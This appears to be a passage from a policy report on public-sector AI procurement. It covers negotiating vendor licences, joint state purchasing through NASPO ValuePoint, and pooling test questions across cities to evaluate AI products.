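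For products sold on standard terms, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the vendor's licence with the buyer's requirements to find the gaps, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The buyer can close some gaps without the vendor's agreement. It can test the product with its own questions unless the licence forbids it, sign for one year instead of five, and refuse to connect the product to sensitive systems. These steps don't give the buyer access to the developer's internal tests or warnings about incidents elsewhere. If the use is dangerous enough to require those, the buyer should not accept the product on the vendor's terms.

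### Buying and testing together

American states already buy most of their AI jointly. One state negotiates a contract through NASPO's ValuePoint programme, and other states and cities can adopt it. In a 2023 collection of about 600 state AI contracts, more than four in five came through the programme. Kim and Kesari say joint buying can increase bargaining power and reduce administrative costs, but warn that a weak contract spreads to everyone who adopts it.

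Their own figures suggest that joint buying has not yet produced strong safety terms. Utah, which initiated many of the NASPO agreements, was one of the three states where so few provisions concerned fairness or accountability. Nobody has compared joint and separate buying, so joint buyers might have obtained even less on their own. But a group's bargaining power can't secure safety terms that the group doesn't ask for, so the lead state needs to include them in the original contract.

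There is even less evidence on pooled testing of AI products. The nearest example is a GovAI Coalition project in which members pooled local phrases and their translations to improve AI translation of public notices. Miller recalled that it covered about 50 languages. The project shows that public bodies can build shared material, which a joint test would need. If 40 cities each wrote 25 questions, they would have the 1,000 needed for the housing test, and splitting 50 hours of marking equally would take each city 75 minutes.

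Housing law differs from state to state, so a shared set of questions would work better for data leaks and forged documents than for legal advice. A vendor that had seen the questions in one city could also prepare for them in the next, so the group would have to replace many of them after every tender.
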